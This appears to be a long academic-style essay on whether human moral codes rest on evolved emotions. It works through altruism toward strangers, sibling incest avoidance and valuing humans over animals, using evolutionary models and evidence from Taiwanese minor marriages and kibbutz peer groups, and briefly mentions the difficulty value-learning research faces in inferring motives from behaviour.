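# Evolved Emotional Responses and Human Moral Values: The Evidence, and What It Means for Learning Values from Behaviour

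## Background: the claim that moral codes rest on evolved feelings

Many biologists and psychologists hold that human moral codes rest on emotional responses shaped by natural selection. A moral code, or moral system, is an explicit set of rules that a group shares about how everyone ought to act. Customs, religious codes, laws and ethical theories all count. An emotional or affective response is a feeling, such as disgust, affection, guilt or anger, that a situation triggers and that inclines a person to act. On this view, the feelings are much older than the codes and are the source of much of their content. Three cases make the view easier to examine: helping a stranger, sex between siblings, and weighing a human life against the lives of animals.

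In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Charles Darwin describes a man or boy who has never before risked his life for anyone but plunges into a torrent to save a drowning stranger. Moral codes widely praise altruism toward non-relatives, meaning helping people who are not genetic kin to one's own detriment, and some demand it. The feeling behind it is harder to explain, because natural selection seemingly should have eliminated a tendency to risk death for a non-relative.

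The children of a brother and sister die young or suffer inherited disorders more often than other children, so an aversion to sex between siblings has an obvious advantage. It is harder to explain why so many societies forbid such unions if most people already have no wish to sleep with a brother or sister.

Many people would save one human before several animals, and legal codes punish killing a person far more heavily than killing an animal. Speciesism, used as a neutral term, means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. The preference for humans might come from an evolved partiality to one's own kind, from upbringing, or from a considered view about humans' capacity to think and suffer. Darwin's observations do not fit well with a simple instinct to favour one's own species. He held that animals' social feelings extend only to members of their own community,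 never to the whole species, and he described a little monkey at the Zoological Gardens that attacked a fierce baboon to save its human keeper.

### Why a feeling spread, and what moves a person now

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986), a philosopher and a biologist, describe how natural selection works on inherited differences. The members of a population vary in nearly every trait of anatomy, physiology and behaviour. Individuals with certain combinations of traits survive and reproduce better than others, and the genes behind those combinations become more common from one generation to the next.

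Feelings can spread by the same process. Darwin compared pleasure in company to hunger. An animal eats because it is hungry, and hunger spread because animals that felt it ate and lived. He thought pleasure in company spread in a similar way, because the individuals that most enjoyed being with their fellows would best escape danger, while loners died in greater numbers. Biologists call this evolutionary history the ultimate cause of a behaviour, and the mechanism that now produces the behaviour its proximate cause. Wilson (1979), in *Comparative Social Theory*, assigns proximate causes to neuroscience, endocrinology and genetics, and ultimate causes to the study of evolution. An evolved response is one whose underlying mechanism spread because it raised the reproductive success of those who had it.

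The rescuer in the torrent can care only about the person drowning, even if the capacity to care spread because it aided reproduction. People who confuse his motive with the evolutionary cause tend to conclude that he is secretly selfish, but that does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates biological altruism, which concerns effects on reproduction and needs no motive, from psychological altruism, which means caring about others and benefiting them for their own sake. Motive and evolutionary cause can also differ when siblings avoid incest. Ruse and Wilson note that most societies do not widely recognise the biological harm of inbreeding, so a person who recoils from the idea is probably not thinking about birth defects. People also cannot see genetic relatedness directly, so a mechanism for avoiding inbreeding has to depend on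 an observable cue, such as having grown up together.

Explanations of why a trait evolved are easy to invent, and some popular ones are weaker than they seem. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) argues that one familiar account, in which the moral emotions evolved in small groups whose members cooperated with each other and fought other groups, is more controversial than many writers on ethics assume.

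### Feeling, preference, judgement and rule

Much of the argument over evolved morality turns on four things that ordinary speech lumps together.

| | A stranger in need | Sex between siblings | A human life against animal lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Distress at the stranger's danger | Disgust at the thought | Stronger alarm for the person |
| Personal preference | "I want to help" | "I would rather not" | "I would save the person" |
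| Moral judgement | "Anyone who can help ought to" | "It is wrong for anyone" | "Everyone should put the person first" |
| Shared rule | A custom or law that requires rescue | A ban on sibling marriage | A law of murder that covers only humans |

Any of these can occur without the others. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz points out that people find rotting food disgusting but feel no shame after eating mouldy bread by accident, and would not condemn someone else who did. He also describes work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who told people about a man who uses a chicken carcass for sex. American college students found the story disgusting but did not call the man immoral, while poorer Brazilians condemned him. So disgust alone does not determine whether someone makes a moral judgement.

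For Prinz, a dislike of an act becomes a moral attitude when a person is disposed to feel guilt or shame for doing it himself and anger, contempt or a similar emotion when somebody else does it, even if he is not involved. Ruse and Wilson make the same distinction when they remark that "Killing is wrong" conveys more than "I don't like killing". A rule also needs a community that holds its members to it. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, treats a norm as a principle about what people must, may or must not do that the community regards as worth following for its own sake. Some norms are rarely stated, such as the one against sitting right beside a stranger when other seats are free.

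Prinz's definition builds emotion into moral judgement, so anyone who adopts it has partly decided in advance that feelings matter to morality. *Questioning origins* (2025) raises a related difficulty for every account of this kind. Anyone who gives such an account must decide which emotions are the moral ones, and that decision already involves ethical assumptions.

### From Darwin to Ruse and Wilson

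Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. Social instincts make the animal enjoy its companions and feel some sympathy for them, and a better intellect lets it keep remembering what it has done. Hunger and the wish for revenge are strong for a while and then fade, but the social feelings are always there. A person who remembers giving in to a passing desire therefore feels remorse, because the lasting one is still unsatisfied. Darwin gave the example of a swallow that deserts her nestlings when the urge to migrate takes hold. If she could not stop picturing them dying of cold and hunger, he wrote, she would be in agony. Language then lets a community tell its members what it expects of them, and habit strengthens their obedience.

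Darwin thought the demands of such a conscience would depend on the animal. If people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he supposed, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The Darwin Correspondence Project records that *The Times* condemned his theory for undermining social order and that the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutality of bees moral.

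He made more cautious claims about incest than his successors did. He could not say how the abhorrence of it arose, and he thought it was not quite universal. He doubted whether some tribes found incest any more horrifying than marriage between an unrelated man and woman with the same name. He also admitted that people cannot tell by introspection whether sympathy is an ancient instinct or something each person acquires in early childhood.

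A century later, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner saw moral rules as conditioned behaviour and thought the right rewards could lead people to judge virtually anything right or wrong. Edward O. Wilson took the opposite side in 1975, proposing to take ethics away from philosophers for a time and hand it to biology. In his 1979 lecture he wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash", a short one for eating and facial expressions and a very long one for dress and religious ritual.

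Ruse and Wilson's 1986 paper gives the claim its clearest form. They argue that epigenetic rules, which are genetically based processes of development, guide human thinking by predisposing people toward one or a few options without forcing any of them. Their best-documented example concerns colour vocabulary rather than morals. When speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart of the spectrum, the words clustered around blue, green, yellow and red. The Dani of New Guinea had very few colour words of their own, so researchers taught invented ones to volunteers. The volunteers learned words centred on those four clusters about twice as fast as words placed off-centre.

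Ruse and Wilson then apply the idea to siblings. They argue that inbreeding lowered reproductive success, so selection favoured a sensitive period, from birth to about age six, during which children who live in close contact lose the ability to form strong sexual bonds with each other later (the Westermarck effect). Adults who felt this inhibition came to share a sense that sibling sex was inappropriate, and in many societies they produced prohibitions and cautionary myths. On this account, formal incest taboos culturally reinforce an automatic inhibition. Ruse and Wilson cite simulations in support. When people have a strong bias against sibling incest and are relatively indifferent to what others prefer, nearly all the simulated societies reject it. With a weaker bias, the typical society moves toward the middle of the scale between rejection and acceptance, and if people care much more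 about each other's preferences, societies split into two groups. Ruse and Wilson call these models crude. Even a good model would explain only how personal rejection becomes common, without explaining how it becomes a prohibition. Cofnas criticises the same step, writing that private inhibitions and social taboos are very different things. He adds that Wilson later allowed that some cultures may have noticed the harm to offspring and banned incest for that reason, though Wilson still thought the inhibition was the usual source.

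### Ayala's division and Prinz's doubt

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala asked separately whether biology gives people the capacity to judge actions right or wrong and whether it fixes the norms they judge by. The capacity need not fix the norms, just as a biological capacity for language doesn't determine whether a child will speak Spanish or Chinese. He argued that the capacity is biological and arises from three abilities that come with high intelligence: foreseeing the consequences of an act, ranking outcomes as better or worse, and choosing between alternatives. In his view, selection favoured intelligence because it helped early humans make and use tools, and moral judgement was a side effect. He attributed the norms largely to culture, since moral codes differ enormously between populations and can change within a generation. But he accepted that no code lasts long in outright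 conflict with human biology, and that predispositions such as parental care influence moral codes.

Ayala could be right about the origin of the capacity for moral judgement even if Ruse and Wilson are right about incest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, moral judgement might be a by-product of intelligence while evolved emotions deeply shape what people judge. Selection might instead have favoured the capacity directly, while people reach particular moral conclusions by reflection, as they do in physics. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) defends this second possibility by comparing morality to mathematics, where evolved dispositions do not dictate the results. Ayala's main evidence, the variation between moral codes, therefore has to be weighed separately for each norm. It is strong evidence against an evolved source for a dietary law, but very weak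 evidence against one for the duty to feed one's children.

Prinz doubts that morality is innate in any useful sense. He thinks people build it from ordinary emotions, emotions about emotions (such as guilt at feeling no guilt), the ability to take another's point of view, and social tendencies such as reciprocity. Every society constructs stable rules of conduct because every society needs them. He grants that humans may have an innate tendency to avoid incest, but argues that people do not need a moral rule against what they already avoid. Avoidance becomes a taboo only when a culture punishes offenders and teaches them shame.

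That argument supports Prinz's conclusion less than he wants, because a rule can be aimed at the few people who would otherwise do what it forbids. Communities forbid murder, for example, though most people have no wish to commit it. Still, Prinz's views and those of Ruse and Wilson are closer than they first appear. Both sides can accept an evolved aversion, and both say that culture adds something to it. They disagree about whether culture only strengthens the aversion or creates something new.

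### What "innate" can mean, and how to recognise it

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "innate". Prinz calls a psychological trait innate if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to that trait. Such a trait need not be present at birth, fixed, or independent of experience. Prinz sorts innate traits by how flexible they are. Much insect behaviour is rigid. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish, can take either of two forms, and when the male that leads a harem dies, the largest female becomes male. A starling can learn an open-ended range of songs, using mechanisms that evolved for song learning.

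Prinz contrasts these with two sorts of by-product. Skinner's pigeons played toy pianos through general-purpose learning. Circus fleas "play catch" because the trainer coats the ball in a chemical they instinctively push away, so an evolved reaction produces a behaviour it did not evolve to produce. Prinz thinks morality resembles both cases. By his definition, a sexual aversion to siblings could be innate even if it needs years of shared childhood to develop, but the taboo against incest is not innate.

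Four signs are evidence that a response evolved, but each has a weakness. One is sensitivity to specific cues, especially cues that mattered in the distant past. Ruse and Wilson observe that people readily acquire phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but very rarely of cars, guns or electric sockets, which are more dangerous now. However, learning can attach a feeling to nearly anything. Prinz reports an experiment in which psychologists hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an arbitrary word, such as "often". Those people then judged characters more harshly when the word appeared in a story.

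Recurrence across cultures, as with colour words, is another sign that a trait is innate. Prinz replies that most cultures also have fire, clothing and weapons, and that many have taxes. People with similar minds who face similar problems will often find the same solution.

Early development of a response is also evidence that it evolved, since a response that appears before much teaching is unlikely to come from teaching. But teaching starts very early. Prinz cites research in which parents of three-year-olds already disciplined moral offences differently from breaches of convention. Late development is also weak evidence that a response is learned, since puberty comes late and is not learned.

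The last sign is that the response persists despite contrary teaching. Ruse and Wilson say that the sexual inhibition between childhood companions survives even when the pair are unrelated and their elders encourage them to marry. This is perhaps the most telling of the four signs, because the response goes against what the culture encourages. But people can also feel strongly about learned rules. Darwin mentions reports of Hindus who were deeply shaken by eating unclean food, and concludes that breaking a rule the community holds sacred can stir the deepest feelings without any special instinct behind it. The case that a response evolved is much stronger when it shows all four signs than when it shows only one.

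### Three questions

The subject raises three questions. Do evolved responses of this kind exist in the three cases? If so, do they shape moral systems, and how much? And what can an observer learn about a person's values from their behaviour?

Answering yes to the first question does not mean the answer to the second is also yes, as Prinz's treatment of incest shows. The third is hard even for someone who has answered the first two. A woman who never sleeps with her brother may be disgusted by the idea, indifferent to it, suppressing a desire because she believes incest is wrong, or afraid of what the neighbours would do. The man in the torrent may act from sympathy, duty, or the love of praise, which Darwin thought was very powerful in human beings. The outward act is the same whatever the motive, which is a problem for anyone who can observe only the acts, including researchers in value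 learning, who try to have machines infer what people value from what they do and say.

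## Evolutionary models: which feelings selection should favour

To find out whether a feeling could have spread, biologists model individuals who act on it and individuals who do not, and compare how many copies of the relevant genes each kind leaves in the next generation. The models deal with feelings only indirectly. Emotions are not behaviours, as the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2016) points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, but guilt can still raise a person's reproductive success by changing how the person behaves.

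### Help for relatives

Someone who gives food to a hungry sister may raise fewer children as a result, but the sister may carry the same genes and pass them on. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such help pays. Selection favours it if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their genetic relatedness. Biologists call the quantity at stake inclusive fitness, a measure of reproductive success that counts effects on relatives, each weighted by r. Full siblings have an r of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. Help that costs the helper one child must therefore give a sibling more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight.

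Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, explain the rule by imagining people with different inherited tendencies. Suppose a piece of food would let its owner raise one more child, or let the owner's sibling raise three more. Giving it to the sibling leaves 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 copies of the gene for giving, while keeping it leaves one copy of the gene for keeping. If the sibling would raise only 1.5 more children, giving leaves 0.75 copies, so keeping is better. People who give in the first case and keep in the second will eventually replace both those who never give and those who give whenever the sibling gains more than they lose. The same calculation applies to harming a sibling for one's own advantage. None of this depends on repayment, so selection should favour a less conditional affection for siblings than for friends.

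### Mating between siblings

Everyone carries some harmful recessive genes, which do damage only when a child inherits a copy from each parent. Unrelated parents seldom carry the same ones. If a woman carries such a gene, there is a 1/2 chance that her full brother carries it too, and if he does, a 1/4 chance that both pass it to a given child. A child of theirs therefore has a 1/8 chance of inheriting two copies. Cosmides and colleagues estimate that each person carries the equivalent of at least one or two genes that would stop a child with two copies from ever reproducing. With two such genes, the siblings' children lose a quarter of their reproductive success on average.

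That calculation counts only the harm to the children. Inbreeding also has a genetic benefit, which the biologist Geoffrey Parker pointed out in 1979. *What Happens after Inbreeding Avoidance?* (Duthie and Reid, 2015) explains it. Suppose a woman will have four children whoever the father is, and her brother can father them without losing any chance to have children with other women. The table gives the average number of copies of any one gene among those four children.

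| | Copies of a gene of hers | Copies of a gene of his |
|---|---|---|
| She mates with an unrelated man | 2 | 1 |
| She mates with her brother | 3 | 3 |

If inbreeding kills a fraction d of the children, 3(1 − d) copies survive. This is worse than the sister's alternative of 2 copies only when d exceeds one third, and worse than the brother's alternative of 1 only when d exceeds two thirds. When d is between those values, selection favours reluctance in the sister and willingness in the brother.

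This result depends heavily on the assumption that the brother loses nothing by marrying his sister. Suppose instead that he could have four children with an unrelated woman, but would have none of them if he married his sister. If both siblings marry out, each has two copies of a gene through his or her own children and one through the other's, or three in all. If they marry each other, each has 3(1 − d), so avoidance is better whenever d is greater than zero.

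Kokko and Ots (2006), in *When Not to Avoid Inbreeding*, built a fuller model in which animals alternate between looking for a mate and recovering from, or caring for, the last brood. In one case where both sexes cared equally for the young, the threshold fell to about 10 per cent. It could stay well above a third in species that breed quickly and often. Where mates were scarce it could pass two thirds, because an animal that refuses a relative may wait a long time for another mate. Duthie and Reid add that the benefit of refusing a relative depends on what that relative does next. If a sister refused by one brother mates with another brother, his refusal has not prevented any inbred offspring.

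Human children need years of care and fathers often provide some of it, so the human threshold may well be fairly low. The harm from inbreeding may also be greater than a quarter. Cosmides and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Seemanova of women who had children by a father or brother and also by unrelated men. Of the inbred children, 54 per cent died or had a severe mental handicap or congenital disorder, against 8.7 per cent of the others. If every affected child counts as a complete loss, inbreeding reduced the number of healthy children by about half, which is above the sister's threshold in the simple model but below the brother's. This may overstate the harm, since some affected children could presumably have had families of their own, but harsher conditions in the distant past may have increased it. The figures give fairly good reason to expect an aversion to sibling sex in humans, and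 some reason to expect a stronger one in women.

Other animals are a poor guide. A 2021 meta-analysis in *Nature Ecology and Evolution* pooled 139 experimental studies of 88 species, including humans, and found little general avoidance of kin as mates. According to Cosmos' *Animals don't mind inbreeding*, some studies found avoidance and others a preference for relatives, with no preference either way on average. The thresholds make this less surprising. Kokko and Ots had been puzzled that biologists almost never reported animals preferring their kin, and suspected that researchers were explaining such cases away.

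*Incest Isn't Taboo in Nature* (Wilcox) reports that the meta-analysis included only explicit studies of mate choice. In the wild, an animal may rarely have that choice. Pike, Cornwallis and Griffin (2021), in *Why don't all animals avoid inbreeding?*, studied 41 wild species and compared the relatedness of mated pairs with the average relatedness of males and females in the population. Mates were less related than average in 22 of the 34 species classed as suffering from inbreeding, and more related than average in five of the other seven. Pike and colleagues conclude that animals evolve to avoid mating with relatives only where inbreeding does harm and relatives often meet. Seven species is a small sample, and they assumed inbreeding was harmful in species where nobody had checked. Still, human siblings, who share a household for years, meet both conditions. The meta-analysis is therefore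 weak evidence against a human aversion, though it weakens the claim that people must have one because animals in general do.

### Help that comes back

Under Hamilton's rule, selection does not favour helping a non-relative at a loss to oneself, because their relatedness, r, is zero. Darwin described such help in *The Descent of Man*, where a man plunges into a torrent to save a drowning stranger. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, proposed that selection can favour helping non-relatives if the recipient later returns the help, and showed how selection can work against those who take help and give none.

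The usual model is a repeated game. In each round a player can help the other, at a cost c, and the other gains b. A player using the strategy called tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. After each round there is a chance w that the pair will meet again, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain (b − c)/(1 − w). A cheat who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is better when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

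w > c/b

If a helper loses 1 unit of fitness and the recipient gains 4, a population of reciprocators can hold out against cheats only when the chance of meeting again exceeds a quarter. This condition does not explain how reciprocity began, because a lone reciprocator among cheats loses fitness by helping and gets nothing back.

Some animals seem to keep track of who helped them. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues with 32 pairs of flycatchers, small birds that attack owls together. Each pair had one set of neighbours that had helped it before and one that had not, and both sets now had an owl nearby. Thirty pairs went to attack the owl near the neighbours that had helped, two stayed at the nest, and none went to the neighbours that had not.

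Trivers thought that selection for reciprocity had produced friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, some forms of guilt and some kinds of hypocrisy in humans, along with an anger at cheats that he called moralistic aggression. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Emotions about People, Part 1*, matches several of these to moves in the game. Liking someone leads a person to help in the first round. Gratitude leads a person to return help, and anger leads them to withhold it from a cheat. Guilt leads cheats to make amends. Sympathy directs help to people in great need, where a small sacrifice brings a large benefit and so a lot of gratitude.

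### Strangers who may not come back

People also help strangers they do not expect to see again, and they give money away in anonymous one-off games. The formula above should rule this out when w is near zero. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot*, reply that nobody can be sure an encounter is a one-off. Two people might meet again as long as both are alive, and when people lived in small populations and travelled on foot, a first meeting was a sign that there could be another.

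Helping a stranger who never returns loses a person much less than refusing one who would have become a lasting partner. Suppose the wasted help is a loss of 1 and a lasting partnership is a gain of 20. If the chance of a partnership is p, helping brings 20p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p is greater than 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. A person who is 90 per cent sure of never seeing the stranger again should still help.

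Delton and colleagues tested the idea with computer simulations that ran for 10,000 generations. In each generation, 500 agents met in pairs, and the program randomly assigned each pair to play one round or several. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated encounters, though the ranges for single and repeated encounters overlapped. The agent then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout, and had offspring in proportion to its winnings.

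In one set of simulations, agents judged whether an encounter was a one-off as accurately as the number they saw allowed. How often they cooperated when they believed it was a one-off could evolve, starting near zero. Half the encounters were repeated, help gave the recipient three times what the helper gave up, and the belief was wrong 16 per cent of the time. Cooperation under that belief evolved to 87 per cent when repeated encounters averaged five rounds, and to 96 per cent when they averaged ten. Against a partner who starts by cooperating, tit-for-tat earns 2 per round, or 10 over five rounds, while defection earns 3 once. Defecting therefore loses 7 if the encounter is repeated, and cooperating loses 1 if it is a one-off. Cooperating was the better choice because, with a 16 per cent chance that the encounter was repeated, the expected loss was 1.12 from defecting and 0.84 from cooperating.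 When agents could judge more accurately, so that the belief was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, they still cooperated under it 47 per cent of the time if repeated encounters averaged ten rounds.

In another set, the agents always defected if they believed an encounter was a one-off, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe this could evolve. They came to need so much that they cooperated in about 60 per cent of real one-off encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. The two sets of agents behave in much the same way, but we would describe people like them quite differently. The first kind gives to a stranger even when it expects never to meet them again, while the second gives because it isn't convinced that they won't meet again. The model gives no reason to think humans are more like one than the other.

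Generosity did not evolve when the benefits of cooperating and the length of partnerships were both small. The agents also had only two strategies to choose from, and McNally and Tanner's critique added more flexible and forgiving ones. In reply, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) maintained that uncertainty about which encounter will be the last should generally favour generosity wherever cooperation is beneficial. A bigger limitation, at least for Darwin's rescuer, is that helping becomes harder to explain when the helper has more to lose. If a helper loses 20 instead of 1 when help is wasted, the chance of a partnership has to exceed a half. The model therefore explains small favours, such as giving a tourist directions, much better than dangerous rescues, such as jumping into a flooded river.

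### Cultural group selection

A rival account starts from differences between groups. People learn much of their behaviour from those around them, so neighbouring groups can have different norms about sharing or fighting. Groups whose norms make their members cooperate tend to grow, win conflicts and attract imitators, so their norms spread. Henrich and Muthukrishna, who describe humans as a cultural species, therefore give social norms and institutions a large role in explaining cooperation.

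A practice can become less common within every group and still become more common overall. In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each, with 80 sharers in one and 20 in the other. Sharers do a little worse than the others in their group, and five in each group stop sharing. But the group with more sharers survives bad years and doubles in size, which gives it 150 sharers among 200 people. The other group stays at 100 people, with 15 sharers. The overall proportion of sharers has risen from 50 to 55 per cent.

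Group selection stops if the groups become alike. This is a serious problem for genetic versions, because migrants bring their genes with them and have children in their new home. Cultural differences can survive migration because migrants can adopt local customs, particularly if the locals punish those who don't. Punishment also reduces the advantage of not sharing. Over many generations, life under enforced norms might then favour people who easily feel shame or guilt at breaking them. If so, the rule would have come before the feeling for some kinds of altruism, the reverse of the order Ruse and Wilson proposed for incest.

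Delton and colleagues object that accounts of this kind often depend on many untested assumptions, though they do not claim that reciprocity is the only force behind human cooperation. Reciprocity, as Krasnow and Delton (2016) describe it, depends on how long a relationship will last, so generosity should rise and fall with signs of a shared future. If cultural group selection is the main cause, generosity should instead follow local norms and vary considerably between societies. Both could be true, and evidence for one would be only weak evidence against the other.

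### Why selection works through cues

Selection can favour responses to things that people can perceive and that used to go along with reproductive success. People do not need to want to spread their genes for this to work, and Cosmides and colleagues argue that no mind could act on such a wish anyway. Nobody deciding whether to share a meal can work out how many grandchildren will result. The taste for sugar and fat is a simple example of a favoured response. It led people to nourishing food when such food was hard to get, and it persists where ice cream is cheap, even though it can lead to diabetes there.

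The b and c in Hamilton's rule are likewise average effects over a long past, and no one can see r. People could not learn from experience which signs indicate a sibling, because to check a sign they would already have to know who their siblings were. So Cosmides and colleagues expect the relevant cues to be part of the evolved mechanism. An older child can see its mother nursing a baby. A younger child never saw an older sibling being nursed as a baby, but can use coresidence, the time they spend living together while growing up. Hunter-gatherer bands often split and re-formed, so children who stayed together for many years were usually siblings. On this proposal, the mind combines the cues into a single estimate of kinship, and a high estimate both strengthens the wish to help someone and makes the idea of sex with them disgusting.

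Different problems call for different cues. Cosmides and colleagues argue that sharing food widely is advantageous when hunting success is mostly luck, and much less so when it depends on effort, so signs of bad luck should make people more willing to share than signs of laziness. If they are right, evolution probably left people with several partialities that can conflict, rather than one general benevolence.

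### Human and animal lives

None of these models directly predicts that people will value a human life above an animal's. Any two people share nearly all their DNA, but kin selection does not favour kindness to people in general, because r measures how much more likely than average someone is to carry the same gene as the helper. An unrelated person is no more likely than average to carry it. A gene that made people kind to every human being would help those who lacked it as much as those who had it, so it would not spread. Hamilton's rule therefore favours helping a stranger's child no more than helping a calf.

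Reciprocity can also occur between species. The first example in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* is cleaning symbiosis, in which one animal removes parasites from another of a different species. Similarly, a sheepdog may do far more for its owner in return for food and shelter than a foreigner the owner will never meet. Group loyalty extends to only some humans. Cosmides and colleagues note that killing a rival from another group commonly brings pride and praise, while killing a member of one's own group brings shame and anger.

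A preference for humans could still be a by-product of these responses, since human faces, speech and crying resemble the cues that once identified relatives, partners and group members, and most animals have few of these cues. But the preference should then be uneven. A dog that grew up with the family might matter more than a stranger, useful animals more than useless ones, and an enemy hardly at all. Hunters who cared as much about their prey as about themselves would have gone hungry, which accounts for a low regard for prey but not for a high regard for every human being. These models don't predict a moral code that protects all humans equally and other animals far less, so at least part of it probably comes from somewhere else.

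### What a model can establish

A model can sometimes show that a popular explanation fails, such as the idea of a gene for kindness to all humans. It can also show that a trait would spread under certain conditions, but not that those conditions ever held or that the trait spread for that reason. The arithmetic of inbreeding is sound, but it predicts a preference for relatives in many species where biologists have hardly ever reported one. Hamilton's rule, by contrast, holds in its most general form for every trait under natural selection, even when relatedness (r) is zero, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*. This is why biologists can reasonably disagree about what the rule explains.

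Generosity to strangers fits at least two of the theories above, so it cannot distinguish between them. Mistakes are more informative. Ruse and Wilson described sexual inhibition between unrelated childhood companions. This inhibition is a mistake, since avoiding each other does their genes no good, but it is the mistake we would expect if the mind uses a shared childhood as its sign of kinship.

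## Records and surveys of people raised together

In 1891, the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from childhood usually feel no sexual interest in each other as adults, and feel aversion if they think about sex together. This is now called the Westermarck effect. For much of the twentieth century, most anthropologists preferred Sigmund Freud's opposite view, that a child's earliest desires are incestuous and that opposition to them comes later, from outside. To decide between the two views, it would help to know what happens when an unrelated boy and girl grow up together and nobody objects to their marrying.

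Biologists can test the effects of being raised together by moving newborn animals from one litter to another. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) describes such an experiment on Belding's ground squirrels. Squirrels that had grown up together showed equally little aggression towards each other as adults, whether or not they were related. Researchers cannot ethically assign human babies to families to see whom they desire twenty years later, so they have studied customs that happened to bring unrelated children up together, and differences between ordinary families. But chance did not decide who grew up with whom in either case, so people raised together may differ from other people in other ways too.

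### Child brides in Taiwan

Until the middle of the twentieth century, many families in Taiwan and mainland China obtained a wife for their son by adopting or buying a girl, often a baby, and raising her alongside him. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls these minor marriages. A woman who had a son and then a daughter would commonly give the daughter away and nurse her son's future wife in her place. In what Wolf calls major marriages, the couple married as young adults and usually first met on their wedding day. Minor marriage comes close to the ideal test, because the couple were unrelated and the family wanted them to have children.

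In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf draws on registers that Taiwan's Japanese colonial police began in 1905. Heads of households and villages had to report every birth, death, marriage and divorce within ten days. Wolf reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from these records. Women adopted early by their husbands' families had 40 per cent lower fertility than women in major marriages, and were about three times as likely to divorce. He also drew on interviews with relatives and neighbours about the extramarital affairs of 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to look for sex outside marriage. This is the weakest of the three results, since neighbours who knew that such marriages were often unhappy may have been quicker to suspect an affair.

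The girl's age on arrival made a large difference. Wives who had joined the family before their first birthday had 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 229 for those who came at three and 266 for those who came at nine. Wolf also calculated a score that subtracts five births for every divorce, his rough estimate of how many children a divorced woman would have had if she had stayed married. The gap is wider on that score, with 122 for girls who came as babies and 248 for those who came at nine. He concludes that living together at any time before the age of ten reduces attraction, and that the first two or three years matter most.

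Low fertility can have causes other than a lack of desire. Fessler and Navarrete, in *Third-party attitudes toward sibling incest*, point out that foster families often mistreated these girls, and a bride who hated the household might well avoid her husband or leave him. Wolf had answered that women in such a patriarchal society had little power to refuse, but Fessler and Navarrete think the evidence, including some of Wolf's later work, shows that they had more say. Mistreatment could also explain why these marriages fared worse when the girl was adopted as a baby, since she would have been mistreated for more years.

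The effect of the husband's age is harder to explain this way. When the girl arrived as a baby, the couple's later fertility was between 179 and 191 at every age of the boy from one to seven, but 238 if he was eight. A mother-in-law would hardly have treated the baby better because her son was eight instead of seven, but a boy of eight was already at school and probably played with the girl much less. The evidence is thin, however, because few couples were so far apart in age, and the figure dropped again among those with the largest gaps.

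Wolf also used the records to study which partner felt the aversion. He infers that boys and girls are equally sensitive, and that the aversion depends on the age of whichever partner is younger when they meet. Fertility depended heavily on the wife's age at first meeting and hardly at all on the husband's, which could suggest that only the wife's feelings mattered. But about 5 per cent of the brides had joined the family before their future husband was born, so he was the baby when they met. Fertility in those marriages was 193, almost as low as the 180 for similar couples in which the girl was the baby.

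He considers three explanations for this. His colleague Hill Gates suggested that children nursed by the same woman come to smell alike, which puts them off each other. This would explain why a boy of any age lost interest in a girl his mother had nursed, but not why girls adopted after the age of three were affected too. The psychologist Eleanor Maccoby observed that children increasingly play with their own sex from about the third year, so a girl who arrived later would have spent less time with the boy. Wolf's own explanation is that a small child becomes attached to an older one, who responds by looking after it, and that both attachment and caregiving are incompatible with sexual desire. He notes that the registers contain enough information to test all three, but that the work would be enormous. For example, they could show whether the adoptive mother had recently lost a baby or given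 one away, and so could have nursed the girl.

### Peer groups on the kibbutz

In many kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, children grew up from birth in groups of about 15 unrelated children of the same age. They ate, slept and showered together, and spent at most three hours a day with their parents and siblings. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher looked at nearly 3,000 marriages of people raised in this system and found only 14 between members of the same peer group.

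Whether fourteen marriages between peers is very few depends on how many there would have been by chance. Suppose each person had seven peers of the opposite sex and met 700 other possible partners, in other age groups, in other kibbutzim and in the army. If they chose at random, about one person in a hundred would marry a peer, which makes 30 marriages out of 3,000. Fessler and Navarrete mention two reasons to expect few such marriages even without any aversion. Couples preferred a difference in age, which ruled out most people from the same nursery, and compulsory military service introduced everyone to many strangers. Fourteen might therefore be well below chance or not far from it.

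Shepher also argued from these marriages that the aversion develops during a sensitive period in the first six years of life, because the partners in eight of the 14 couples had joined the same group only after the age of six. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, replies that the partners in 12 of the 14 couples had joined the same group after the age of three, so by the same reasoning the period could end at three. Fourteen couples are too few to establish which age is correct.

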